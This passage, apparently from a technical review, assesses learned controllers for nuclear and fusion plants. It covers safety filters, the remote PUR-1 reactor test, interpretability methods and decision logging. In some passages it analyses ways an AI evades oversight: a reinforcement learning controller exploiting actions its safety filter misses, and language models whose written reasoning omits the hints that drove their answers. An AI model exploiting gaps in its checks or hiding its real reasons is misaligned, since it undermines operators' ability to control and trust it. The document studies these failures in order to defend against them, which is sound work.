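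A wrong model has the same effect. If the coefficient in the toy plant is really 1.0 and not 0.9, the filter's own "safe" action of +0.9 can take the power to 5.4. Something similar happened in a reactor simulation. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) introduced a reference governor, a filter that checks requested setpoints before ordinary PID controllers carry them out. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) placed such a governor behind a learned supervisor for a salt-cooled reactor. One of the limits was 890 K at a heat exchanger's outlet. In a load-following test, the governor predicted a breach and reduced the requested power. But its fast model slightly underestimated the temperature while the power was changing, and in the more detailed simulation the temperature still went over the limit. This happened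 even though the team had considered the fast model's accuracy when choosing the limits, so a reviewer should ask for a measured bound on the model's error and proof that the filter subtracts it from the margin.

The Framatome results cannot settle this question because the tests do not include a deliberate mismatch between the check's model and the simulated plant. Beja-Battais and colleagues acknowledge that the check relies on an accurate model.

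Reinforcement learning makes errors in the filter's model more dangerous. A controller that trains behind a filter loses reward only for the unsafe actions the filter catches. If the actions it misses help the controller follow demand, the controller will learn to use them. The two would then fail together far more often than chance would predict, even with separate computers and sensors. Training the controller on one model and building the filter on another would reduce this risk.

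Harm can also build up while every value stays within its limit. The reference governor checks constraints at each moment, but pump wear may become noticeable only after months or years, so *A Digital Twin Framework* leaves it to a separate planning program. Similarly, when the microreactor controller turned its drums against each other, the extra movement broke no limit in its simulator. Developers can add limits on totals, such as the distance the rods travel in a week, but only for kinds of harm they have thought of.

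Frequent interventions can cause problems too. Rapid switching, known as chattering, wears out pumps and valves. Operators who see corrections every few hours may stop investigating them, and a handover to a backup that does not account for the grid is itself a disturbance. In the Framatome tests, which involved roughly 300 decisions per run, the check rejected about five plans every two days.

### How much credit the layer earns

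Those five rejections every two days are about 900 a year. A protection system might have to act once a year or less, so the same failure probability would produce far more failures in a filter. If the filter wrongly passed one bad plan in 10,000, the lowest failure rate that can be claimed in Britain for a single computer-based safety system, it would do so about once in 11 years. Most of those plans would probably do no harm, since the networks alone broke the limit in only 3 to 6% of runs. But a filter that simulates the whole core is fairly complicated software, and its developer would struggle to justify a failure rate anywhere near one in 10,000.

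Bye writes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. No single computer-based layer can support a claim that strong. A plant could reach that rate by combining a modest claim for the filter and backup with a stronger one for the protection system, provided that the two are independent. The filter should keep the plant inside the band that the accident analysis assumes, while the protection system carries the claim about fuel damage. A developer could then license the filter as good control equipment without having to treat it as a second protection system.

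This leaves a shorter list of things to show about the learned controller itself:

- It has no way to reach the plant except through the filter.
- Its worst combination of rod and boron commands is one that the protection system can handle.
- It does not call on the filter or the protection system more often than the safety case assumes, in the conditions the plant will actually meet.
- It does enough good to justify its presence.

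Engineers can establish the first two from drawings and existing accident analysis. The third needs statistical testing, but 30 simulated years without a failure, as for ordinary control equipment, could be enough if the simulator is accurate. Those tests should use proposals from the trained controller as well as random ones, because the controller may have learned to exploit gaps in the filter that random proposals are unlikely to reveal.

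## What trials on real reactors and fusion machines have shown

A safety filter and the simulations that test it both rely on a model of the plant. A trial on a real machine also includes whatever the model leaves out, such as a noisy sensor or a slow network link. Few learned controllers have been tried on real machines. One has adjusted the power of a small research reactor, and several have controlled plasmas in fusion experiments.

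### The test at Purdue

PUR-1 is a research reactor in a pool of water at Purdue University in Indiana. It may produce at most 12 kilowatts of heat, roughly a 250,000th of what a large power reactor produces. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power ten microwave ovens use. PUR-1 is the only reactor with fully digital instruments and controls that the NRC has licensed, which makes it unusually easy to connect to outside software.

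In July 2026, researchers from Purdue, the University of Illinois and Idaho National Laboratory announced that they had adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho. The link joined the laboratory's supercomputers, the reactor and a Microsoft cloud system in Virginia, according to the laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The team first used an automatic control loop, apparently without a learned program. It then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026), which apparently describes the same test, calls it a first for the United States, a narrower claim than the laboratory's "for the first time".

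The program only had to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, which is easier than following a changing demand. Neither the announcement nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) includes the size of the adjustments, the length of the test or how closely the power stayed on target. Without a comparison between the two stages, outsiders can't tell whether the learned model did better than the simple loop.

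### Why the test could not endanger the reactor

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment Purdue built for this kind of experiment. Outside programs can send commands only to a separate test rig in the pool, which has its own controller and moves its own auxiliary rod. They cannot move the reactor's three ordinary control rods. The auxiliary rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container on an aluminium arm, and moving it changes the reactivity slightly. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. The "auxiliary control rod" in the Idaho test was almost certainly the one on this rig.

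The reactor's licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License*, allows a movable experiment to change reactivity by at most 300 pcm, and the auxiliary rod appears to fit its definition of one. Theos and colleagues calculate that delayed neutrons in PUR-1 account for about 753 pcm. Even if the rod added the full 300 pcm at once, the reactor would stay well short of the point where prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction. The licence also sets a 600 pcm limit, still below 753 pcm, on the reactivity available with every control rod withdrawn.

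The licence documents estimate that a movable experiment could make the power change by less than 12% per second. That is fast enough to cause a setback, an automatic reduction in power, but not a trip. The reactor's own system must act no later than these points:

| Measured condition | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Power rising by 6% per second | Stops operators from withdrawing rods |
| Power rising by 8% per second, or reaching 11 kW | Setback |
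| Power rising by 15% per second, or reaching 12 kW | Trip |

After a trip signal, the safety rods must reach the bottom within one second. People can also trip the reactor with a button on the control console or one in the hallway. Idaho National Laboratory stresses that the reactor's own safety controls had final authority throughout.

The legal obstacles were small too. The licence already lets an automatic servo move the regulating rod, a weak rod that holds the power steady. A university committee must approve every experiment. Under a federal rule, equipment that affects a reactor's power needs the consent of an operator at the controls. A remote program can meet this rule as long as an operator is present and agrees.

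The fuel and cladding must stay below 530 °C. In the transients analysed for the licence, their temperature reached at most 43.2 °C, even when the first trip failed and the reactor kept running up to 18 kW. The safety margin is therefore about 487 °C. Boiling would not begin below 98.6 kW. According to NRC licensing documents, 12 kW is 1/166 of the power at which a loss of coolant could damage fuel, and draining the pool would itself shut the reactor down because the chain reaction needs the water.

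These figures make a good verifiable margin because an outsider can read the limits in a public document and see that no command to the auxiliary rod could threaten the fuel. But establishing this did not require learning anything about the controller.

### What the real equipment revealed

The most useful evidence from Purdue so far concerns the models and instruments that a learned controller would rely on. The university has built a digital twin of PUR-1, a simulation that receives live measurements and updates every second. Theos and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured power while operators twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65%, and back to zero. The average difference was 9.2%. Some of this may come from the low-power stretches, where a small error in watts is a large percentage. Even so, PUR-1 normally operates at no more than 10 kW and the setback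 comes at 11 kW, so a safety filter built on this twin would have to reserve nearly all of that 1 kW gap for the model's error.

A neural network checked only against a simulator can appear much more accurate than it is on the real reactor. One team trained a network to predict how neutrons are distributed in the core, because the detailed simulation takes far too long to run live. The network's predictions differed from the simulation by 3.6% on average. To check the network against the real reactor, the team placed more than 60 gold foils around the edge of the core and measured how radioactive they became. Compared with these measurements, the network was off by 17.8% and the detailed simulation by 6.75%. The foils were in a difficult place for the network, which made its largest errors near the control rods and the boundaries of the modelled region.

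The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave erratic readings, so the team smoothed the data and moved the sensor. In separate tests at the reactor, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds, which left 610 milliseconds of each one-second cycle for everything else. The twin's calculations fitted into that time, but its three-dimensional display sometimes did not. If power were rising at 8% per second, it would be about 8% higher than a one-second-old reading showed.

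The twin can also estimate the reactor's state when data stop arriving, and it raises an alarm when measurements and predictions disagree too much. Theos and colleagues give the example of a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. With one check per second, that would produce about 180 false alarms an hour, so the team adds an extra allowance and counts alarms over time before treating them as a sign of trouble.

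PUR-1 has also probably run with instruments that understated its power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* (2021) includes Purdue's estimate that the reactor may have run for about four hours at 118 to 129% of its maximum permitted power, or 14.2 to 15.5 kW. Five independent methods supported this estimate. The reactor should trip at a measured 12 kW, so its instruments were presumably reading low. The safety analysis had used a figure of 18 kW to allow for a 50% error in measured power, and the estimated power was within that allowance.

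A learned controller using the same readings would have held the reactor at the wrong power while appearing to track its target very well. The reactor's supervisor, True Miller, told Purdue University that the digital system shows power to a fraction of a watt, compared with perhaps plus or minus 5% on the old analogue equipment. The finer resolution is useful, but it does not protect against a calibration error. Nobody could have checked directly whether the reactor was within its safety limit either, because the limit is based on fuel temperature, which PUR-1 does not directly measure, according to NRC documents.

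Purdue is also working on a more careful controller. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a design that first uses fixed rules to restrict the available actions. A neural network then forecasts the effect of each remaining action, the program rules out any that the forecast shows would break a safety constraint, and a scoring system picks the best of the rest. The design resembles the predictive filters that others have tested in simulation. Its forecasts come from a learned model, which is an important weakness because the check may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller. Chatzidakis has not linked this design to the program in the Idaho test.

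A more common intermediate step is to run the learned program on real industrial hardware with a simulated reactor. *ISNPS Tech Report 106* describes networks that ran on a programmable logic controller, the kind of computer that runs factory equipment, and started up a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor. They set the control rods to within 0.7% of the target positions. Such a test can show that a network runs fast enough on plant equipment, but it can't reveal a badly placed ultrasonic sensor.

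### Learned control of fusion plasmas

Fusion researchers have more experience with learned controllers on real machines. Many work with tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers that use magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a controller trained in a simulator had operated a real tokamak's magnetic coils and held the plasma in several shapes. This was an early demonstration of a program learning a difficult physical task in simulation and then performing it on hardware.

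Later work has moved to larger machines. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) reports two experiments with a learned controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In one, the controller had to reduce the distance between the machine's centre and the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, from 1.36 to 1.31 metres. It followed the target closely, and the plasma kept its intended overall shape. However, the two experiments used only two plasma discharges in total, and the comparison with a conventional controller took place in a simulator.

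The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University have gone further with PACMAN, a framework that lets several learned models work together on one machine. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, describes its four stages:

1. The software collects the tokamak's measurements, checks them for errors and puts them in a single package.
2. Learned models read the measurements they need and predict what the plasma is doing or about to do.
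3. Controllers turn those predictions into commands, for example to increase the power of a heating beam.
4. An output stage resolves conflicts between controllers, enforces the hardware's safety limits and sends the commands.

The whole cycle takes about 20 milliseconds. In five experiments on DIII-D, the team used PACMAN to predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge, to control waves driven by fast particles, and to adjust the plasma's density and rotation. In another, a controller trained by reinforcement learning fully controlled the heating systems. Conventional controllers can detect instabilities called tearing modes only after they have begun. In the trials, a learned model predicted one about 200 milliseconds ahead, which gave the controllers roughly ten cycles to change the plasma and avoid it.

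The fourth stage is the most relevant to a reactor. There, the learned models' commands must pass through limits that protect the machine, and those limits don't depend on the models' predictions being right. But every model uses the same set of measurements, so a sensor error that the first stage misses could cause wrong predictions in several of them at once.

Fixed hardware limits are sufficient for a tokamak because losing the plasma does little harm outside the machine. When the plasma cools or touches the wall, fusion stops almost immediately. Operators still want to avoid a sudden loss, which can damage the inside of the chamber and interrupt research for weeks. A power reactor holds enough fuel for more than a year, and its fission products keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces nearly 200 just after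 shutdown, so it must still be cooled. A fixed cap on each command also cannot account for the xenon in the core.

The low stakes also let the fusion team update its models quickly. Installing the first model in PACMAN took months, but the second took a couple of days. Andy Rothstein, one of the lead researchers, welcomes being able to retrain a model and install the new version a week later. This is sensible on a research machine, but in a nuclear plant each new version would restart the count of failure-free tests.

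### What operating plants use AI for

AI in working nuclear plants mostly handles information. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI tool to search plant documents. Theos and colleagues mention that the utility Exelon trained a language model on old incident reports to identify ways that equipment fails, and that Framatome and the French utility EDF use digital twins for training. A mistake in one of these uses would have to go through different steps to affect the reactor than a mistake by an AI that controls it.

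| Use | Example | How a mistake could reach the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Diablo Canyon's search tool | A person believes a wrong answer and acts on it |
| Monitoring | Models that check instruments for drift | Technicians leave a faulty instrument in service |
| Advice | Purdue's display of recommended actions | An operator accepts a bad recommendation |
| Control | The auxiliary rod at PUR-1 | The program sends a bad command |

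Purdue's document assistant is an example of the first row. It answers questions about PUR-1's operating logs, technical specifications and procedures, and shows the passages it used beside each answer. If an operator asks when the reactor blocks rod withdrawal, the answer should be 6% per second, which the operator can check against the passage. A wrong answer could still mislead someone in a hurry. Good results from a search tool, however many plants adopt it, are not evidence that a learned program can safely move control rods.

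### From 12 kilowatts to a power reactor

PUR-1 lacks most of what makes a large reactor hard to control. At such low power, neutrons destroy very little xenon, so changes in power cause almost none of the xenon swings that complicate load-following. The water barely warms either. In one five-hour experiment that Theos and colleagues used to check their model, the temperature near the top of the pool rose by about 0.2 °C an hour. A controller trained there would encounter little of the temperature feedback that helps stabilise a power reactor, and it would have no axial offset to manage. PUR-1 is safe mainly because it is small and has little spare reactivity, and neither is true of a large core.

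Short trials also provide little evidence of reliability. If the program had run for eight hours without a failure, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3,300 per year of operation. British guidance allows 0.1 per year for ordinary control equipment. A single successful day would also be likely to miss slow wear. PUR-1's safety rods have been in use since 1962 without visible deterioration, but an operator does not adjust them every second. A program that adjusted its own rod every second would make 86,400 adjustments a day, and Purdue would need months of operation to find out how that affects the motor.

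The small reactor is much better suited to testing how a controller fails. Because its margin is so large, researchers could cut the network link mid-adjustment, give the program a power reading that is 20% too low, or let its position sensor drift without endangering the fuel. Purdue has already studied several of these faults separately, including bursts of lost data and false sensor readings. A regulator would learn more if researchers ran the learned controller and the simple loop through the same set of faults and published the power traces than from another demonstration of steady operation.

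## Explaining and recording an AI controller's decisions

A power trace shows what a controller did to a reactor, but not why. Engineers can make the reasons easier to find by building a controller that people can read, extracting a readable copy from a neural network, or explaining the network's decisions afterwards. In every case, investigators also need a record of the controller's inputs and actions.

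### Controllers that people can read

The oldest readable controllers are rules that engineers write by hand. A decision tree looks similar, but a program learns it from data. It is a series of yes-or-no tests, each leading to another test or to an action. For the toy power controller, where x is the deviation from target power in percent, a very small tree might be:

- If x is between −1 and 1, do nothing.
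- Otherwise, apply a correction of −0.4x.

The second branch ends in a formula instead of a fixed action. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, learned trees of this kind from an optimising controller, the same general type as the Framatome optimiser. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Collect examples of the optimiser's commands in different states.
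2. Choose some simple mathematical terms for the formulas, such as x and x².
3. Use a solver to find the tests and the formulas together, so that the whole tree matches the optimiser as closely as possible.
4. Let the tree control the simulated plant and compare the results.

The tree controlled a chemical reactor held at constant temperature about as well as the optimiser did, and better than other readable models. That reactor is much simpler than a nuclear core with xenon. The search in step 3 also usually gets slower as the tree grows.

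Another approach uses networks that engineers can convert into formulas after training. *Opening the Black-Box* (Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh, 2025) compared one such type with ordinary networks on eight nuclear datasets, but did not test them in controlling a plant. Researchers can also train a decision tree by trial and error, without any expert or network to copy. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) describes this as a relatively new research direction.

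*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) shows that hand-written rules can help detect falsified readings in real data from PUR-1, the Purdue research reactor. One rule flags a control rod if its recorded position rises by more than 0.7 cm in a second when a separate signal does not show the rod moving out. Two flags in a row count as evidence of false data.

Readers can also find mistakes in such rules. As printed, another rule flags any rod moving by less than 0.7 cm a second. *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) shows readings in which two of the rods take about 300 seconds to reach the bottom after a shutdown. At 0.7 cm a second, the rods would travel more than two metres in that time, which is implausible in such a small reactor, so the printed rule would flag ordinary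 movements. It is probably a misprint, since the team reports less than 1% false positives. A reader can find the mistake with one multiplication, which would be impossible if it were spread across a network's weights.

### Readable copies of a network

Engineers who already have a trained network can extract a tree from it. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this for a network that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how equipment connects inside substations. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) adds a step that makes the tree smaller. Together, the procedure is:

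1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Keep the states in which the decision matters. Dmitruka and Freivalds kept those with at least one line above 85% of its capacity.
3. Fit a tree to these examples, with a cap on its size.
4. Remove branches that make little difference, and merge neighbouring branches that lead to the same action.
5. Test the tree in control of the simulated system.

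Dmitruka and Freivalds limited their tree to 100 final branches, with at most 18 tests before any action. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%. They then ran both the tree and the network on 100 new simulated periods of up to three weeks.

| | No control | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-week periods completed | 3 | 37 | 59 |
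| Average time before failure or the end of the period | 5.5 days | 13.5 days | 16.4 days |
| Most influential inputs | – | How heavily loaded each line was | How the substations were connected |

The tree performed better than the network it was copied from, but that network was a weak baseline. Its training was incomplete, and it still chose partly at random between actions it rated about equally, while the tree always chose the same action in the same state. Copying a well-trained network could easily reduce performance. The tree also briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit in one period that it completed.

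The last row of the table shows why a tree that copies the network well can still explain it badly. If the tree controls the grid, its tests are the real reasons for its actions. But if the network stays in control and engineers use the tree to explain it, they will see substation connections given as the reason for decisions that depended mainly on line loading. The tree would also predict the wrong action in about one case in five. For a reactor controller that decides every ten minutes, that would mean about 31 wrong explanations a day.

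*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, applies extraction to a problem closer to reactor control. It simulates a submarine cooling loop that has lost its pumps, so the water circulates only because hot water rises. A learned controller switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor's heat, and must keep the temperature below a limit as the submarine tilts. The team approximated the controller with a transparent model and plotted its actions. Extraction is easier here because the controller receives only the tilt angle and a few recent temperatures. The load-following network has 52 inputs, so a tree that copied it well might be too large to read.

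### Explaining a decision afterwards

Input attribution estimates how much each of the network's inputs contributed to a decision. It leaves the network unchanged, so the controller performs exactly as before, but the explanation takes extra computing time and may be wrong. The most common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory.

Suppose a controller's boric acid command, in litres, is 10a + 5ab, where a is the axial offset's distance from its target and b is a measure of xenon build-up. At a = 2 and b = 1, the command is 30 litres. To work out how much each input contributed, an engineer chooses a baseline, say a = 0 and b = 0, and changes the inputs one at a time to their actual values, in every possible order.

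| Order | Credit to the axial offset | Credit to xenon |
|---|---|---|
| Axial offset first | 20 | 10 |
| Xenon first | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 5 |

For p inputs, the credit for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the command when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual command and the baseline command. With 52 inputs there are about 4.5 quadrillion sets, so SHAP estimates the credits from a sample of them.

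The choice of baseline changes how much credit each input gets. If the engineer treats b = 1 as normal, xenon gets no credit and the axial offset gets all 30 litres, although the controller and its decision are the same. The choice of baseline mattered at PUR-1, where Dahm and colleagues trained a network to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead from eight signals. For power and rod positions, the team used the first reading in each short window of data as the baseline, and for rates of change they used zero. Long-run averages would have been a poor baseline because the reactor rarely runs near its average power.

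SHAP then divided the prediction error among the signals. To test the method, the team inserted readings from a real shutdown into data from a reactor that was still at power. In the hardest test, they falsified five of the eight signals, leaving intact only the three that showed whether each rod was moving. The complete system, including the hand-written rules, detected false data with more than 93% accuracy and identified its source.

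That method depends on predicting one critical signal, so an attacker who falsifies that signal can undermine it. Vasili and colleagues avoided this by training a network to reconstruct nine signals at once. To test it, they shut the reactor down and replaced the readings with a 20-second recording of earlier steady operation, repeated five times. When up to six signals were false, the system had at least 95% accuracy in identifying how many were false and for how long.

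These are good results for monitoring, but neither study explains a controller's commands. The SHAP module in Purdue's digital twin doesn't either. Theos and colleagues use it to explain the models that predict the reactor's behaviour and detect anomalies, and the controllers run separately from those models. The load-following network's sensitivity maps do describe a controller, but only its average behaviour.

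### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Take the earlier example of the controller that diluted the boron at three in the morning and cited xenon. An engineer who suspects a drifting temperature sensor can test this by changing the inputs:

1. Run the network on the stored inputs and confirm that it gives the same command.
2. Change the xenon estimate to a normal value and run the network again. If the command barely changes, the explanation is probably wrong.
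3. Restore the xenon estimate and replace the suspect temperature with a reading from another sensor. If the dilution command disappears, the sensor caused it.

The test can mislead in two ways. First, the altered inputs may describe a state that no reactor could be in, where the network's response means little. A simulator can help by changing related values together. Second, if high xenon and a high temperature would each trigger dilution, changing only one makes no difference even though both matter, so the engineer has to change both together.

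Another test is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and recalculate the explanation. The new network has learned nothing, so the explanation should change completely. If boron still ranks as the most important input, the explanation probably reflects a property of the data, such as how much each input varies.

Engineers can also compare several explanation methods, but two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For example, if the boric acid pump is already at its maximum, a small change in any input leaves the command the same, so a sensitivity method gives every input a score of zero. SHAP compares the command with a baseline and may attribute most of the difference to the axial offset. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are correct, because two methods with the same poor baseline can make the same mistake.

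The strictest check of an explanation method uses cases in which the true cause is known. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports such a check on seven faults in neural-network programs. SHAP ranked the true cause first in four cases and among the top five in six. With so few cases, the true rate at which SHAP ranks the cause first could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The Purdue studies have far more data, but they check explanations against the signals that the researchers falsified. This shows whether an explanation helps find false signals, but is weaker evidence of whether it describes the network's calculation.

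Even a correct attribution can confuse an operator. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a case in which a network for detecting electrical faults gave the wrong answer although the SHAP contributions seemed to point to a fault. This can happen even when SHAP is correct, because the contributions may raise the score but not enough to cross the alarm threshold. A display should therefore show the baseline, the total and the threshold as well as the contributions.

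### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. This text can make plant data easier to understand. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected GPT-4o to 31 live measurements from a test loop that imitates a reactor. The model attributed a lack of power to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment, and it recommended starting up in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. An operator can check the explanation by looking at the rod position, but it is harder to check whether the text gives the real reason for the model's recommendation.

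*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must determine the answer, include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and be necessary, so that altering it changes the answer. Suppose an agent recommends diluting the boron after reading plant data and a note that the shift supervisor favours dilution. If the recommendation depends on the note but the reasoning mentions only xenon, the reasoning fails the second condition.

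Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In tests that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a step with its opposite, because if the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the input factor that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

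Some findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on one. Most reactor decisions are routine and may require little reasoning, so the reasoning a model writes for them may be less faithful.

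A record of correct answers also does little to show that a model's answers follow from its stated reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, but it found that answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of them, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An operator might therefore have most reason to distrust the stated reasoning in the unusual situations where it would be most useful.

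Adelard asks whether a chain of thought is an explanation or only a form of traceability. On current evidence, it is safer to treat it as traceability. An investigator can use the text to decide which inputs to change first, but a safety case should not rely on it as a true account of the decision.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record has to let an outsider check one control action without relying on anyone's memory. The example below records the toy safety filter's decision at x = 4, under the rule that one step may use at most half the remaining margin. The readings, times and version numbers are invented.

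| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 03:10:00 |
| Raw inputs | Three power channels, reading 4.1%, 4.0% and 3.8% above target |
| Validated input | x = 4.0%, the middle reading; no allowance for sensor error |
| Model version | Learned controller 12, filter 3, with a digital fingerprint of each |
| Estimated margin and uncertainty | 1.0 point now; 1.0 ± 0.5 after the applied action |
| Proposed action | +2.0, with a worst case of 6.1% against a limit of 5% |
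| Filter's verdict | Changed to +0.4, so that the worst case is 4.5% |
| Action taken | +0.4 commanded, +0.4 measured at the equipment |
| Operator response | Named operator acknowledged at 03:10:40 and left the controller on |

The record needs both the raw and the validated inputs because the software that combines the readings can make mistakes. Here a reviewer can see that the filter made no allowance for sensor error. If the highest channel was right, the true deviation was 4.1% and the worst case after the action was 4.59%, which is above the filter's target of 4.5% but within the limit. The record also lists the command separately from its measured effect because a stuck valve could make the two differ.

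For a language-model agent, the inputs include the whole prompt, every document and tool result it received, and the settings that control randomness in its output. The agent's written reasoning also belongs in the record, as long as readers don't mistake it for the cause of the decision.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A controller that acts every ten minutes makes 52,560 decisions a year. At a generous 10 kilobytes each, the records would take up about half a gigabyte.

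### Replay and protection against tampering

To replay a decision, a reviewer loads the recorded software versions, supplies the raw inputs and compares each result, from the validated reading to the final command, with the stored one. A mismatch may mean that the record is incomplete, that someone changed the software, or that the plant ran a different version from the approved one. Small differences can also come from rounding on different hardware, so the licensee should set a tolerance in advance. The record must also include any information the controller carries over from earlier steps. Replay also requires the licensee to keep every old version, which may be impossible if an outside company runs the model and later withdraws it.

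Digital fingerprints make tampering with the log easier to detect. A standard algorithm turns each record into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the record produces a different string. If each record also contains the fingerprint of the one before, anyone who changes an old record has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. Someone who controls the whole log could still do this, so the licensee should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the regulator. The outsider can then detect changes to earlier records without storing any plant data.

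Making a log tamper-proof doesn't protect against data that were false before they reached it. In the attack that Dahm and colleagues simulated, the readings show a shutdown while the reactor is still at power, and a tamper-proof log would preserve those false readings. The log should also include signals that the controller doesn't use, such as whether each rod is moving, so that investigators can look for contradictions.

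A complete record shows what happened. It also shows why the filter changed +2.0 to +0.4, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. It does not show why the learned controller proposed moving the power further from its target. Replaying the decision with the same inputs only confirms that the network would propose +2.0 again, so a reviewer has to alter the inputs to find the cause.

The same limit applies to thousands of records. Lee and colleagues trained a rod-moving language model on a balanced set of four types of rod movement, yet it moved a single bank of rods in more than 95% of its test runs. Moving both banks usually failed, so this tendency looks sensible. But the team never rewarded the model for success, and the log of its commands cannot show how the tendency arose or whether it would persist in an unfamiliar state.

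### Whether high-stakes control needs readable models

Some researchers think high-stakes control should use only readable models. Dmitruka and Freivalds report growing support for the milder view that readable models are preferable when they perform about as well as opaque ones. The IAEA writes that explainability usually takes priority over predictive accuracy in safety-critical applications such as nuclear plants. The best argument for readable models is that reviewers can read the same rules the controller runs, so nobody has to establish whether a separate explanation is faithful.

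Others think tested behaviour matters more than explanation, because a controller can be explained clearly and still perform badly. Lee and colleagues judge their model by the power the simulated reactor reaches rather than by how plausible its commands look. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the AI as a black box and rely on external guards.

Reading a controller's decision tree and testing the controller both have limits. A person can follow one path through a 100-branch tree, but can't work out from the tree alone what a long series of its decisions will do to the plant. Reading the tree would not have revealed the line that went above 120% of its limit. Testing did, but it covers only the conditions that someone included, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC do not accept testing alone for most AI systems. Montana and colleagues sensibly list interpretability and verifiability as separate requirements.

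Experiments can partly answer how much performance a readable controller loses. The IAEA says that accuracy and explainability often conflict. Mitrai's results and the grid study suggest that the loss can be small, but both used fairly simple problems, and the grid study's comparison was against a half-trained network. A fair test for reactors would run a tree and a network on the same load-following task and count the runs in which each broke a limit.

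The two sides also tend to have different regulatory purposes in mind.

| Method | Purpose it serves |
|---|---|
| Readable controller | Design review, in which reviewers compare the rules with the requirements |
| Readable copy of a network | Design review if the copy controls the plant; otherwise, ideas for testing the network |
| Input attribution | Finding faulty sensors and suspicious dependencies |
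| Written reasoning | Tracing what a language model produced and choosing what to test |
| Decision record | Inspection, accident investigation and assigning responsibility |
| Tests and proofs of behaviour | Supporting the safety margin and failure rate in the safety case |

A readable controller would help an American licensee list possible malfunctions for the review of plant changes under section 50.59. Engineers can check what each branch of a decision tree would do with a faulty input. They would still need to run the same closed-loop tests as for a neural network before claiming any safety margin. The IAEA expects a developer who uses an attribution method to support that claim to understand how the method works and what its output implies about the system's performance. For a controller, that means testing the explanations on the controller's own decisions, including some based on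 sensor readings that engineers have deliberately falsified.

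## What experiments with operators show about transparent automation

A faithful explanation of a controller's decision is useful in the control room only if an operator can understand it and act on it in time. Much of the case for keeping a person in charge of a learned controller assumes that operators can do both. Bye questions this assumption, asking whether there can be human oversight without human insight.

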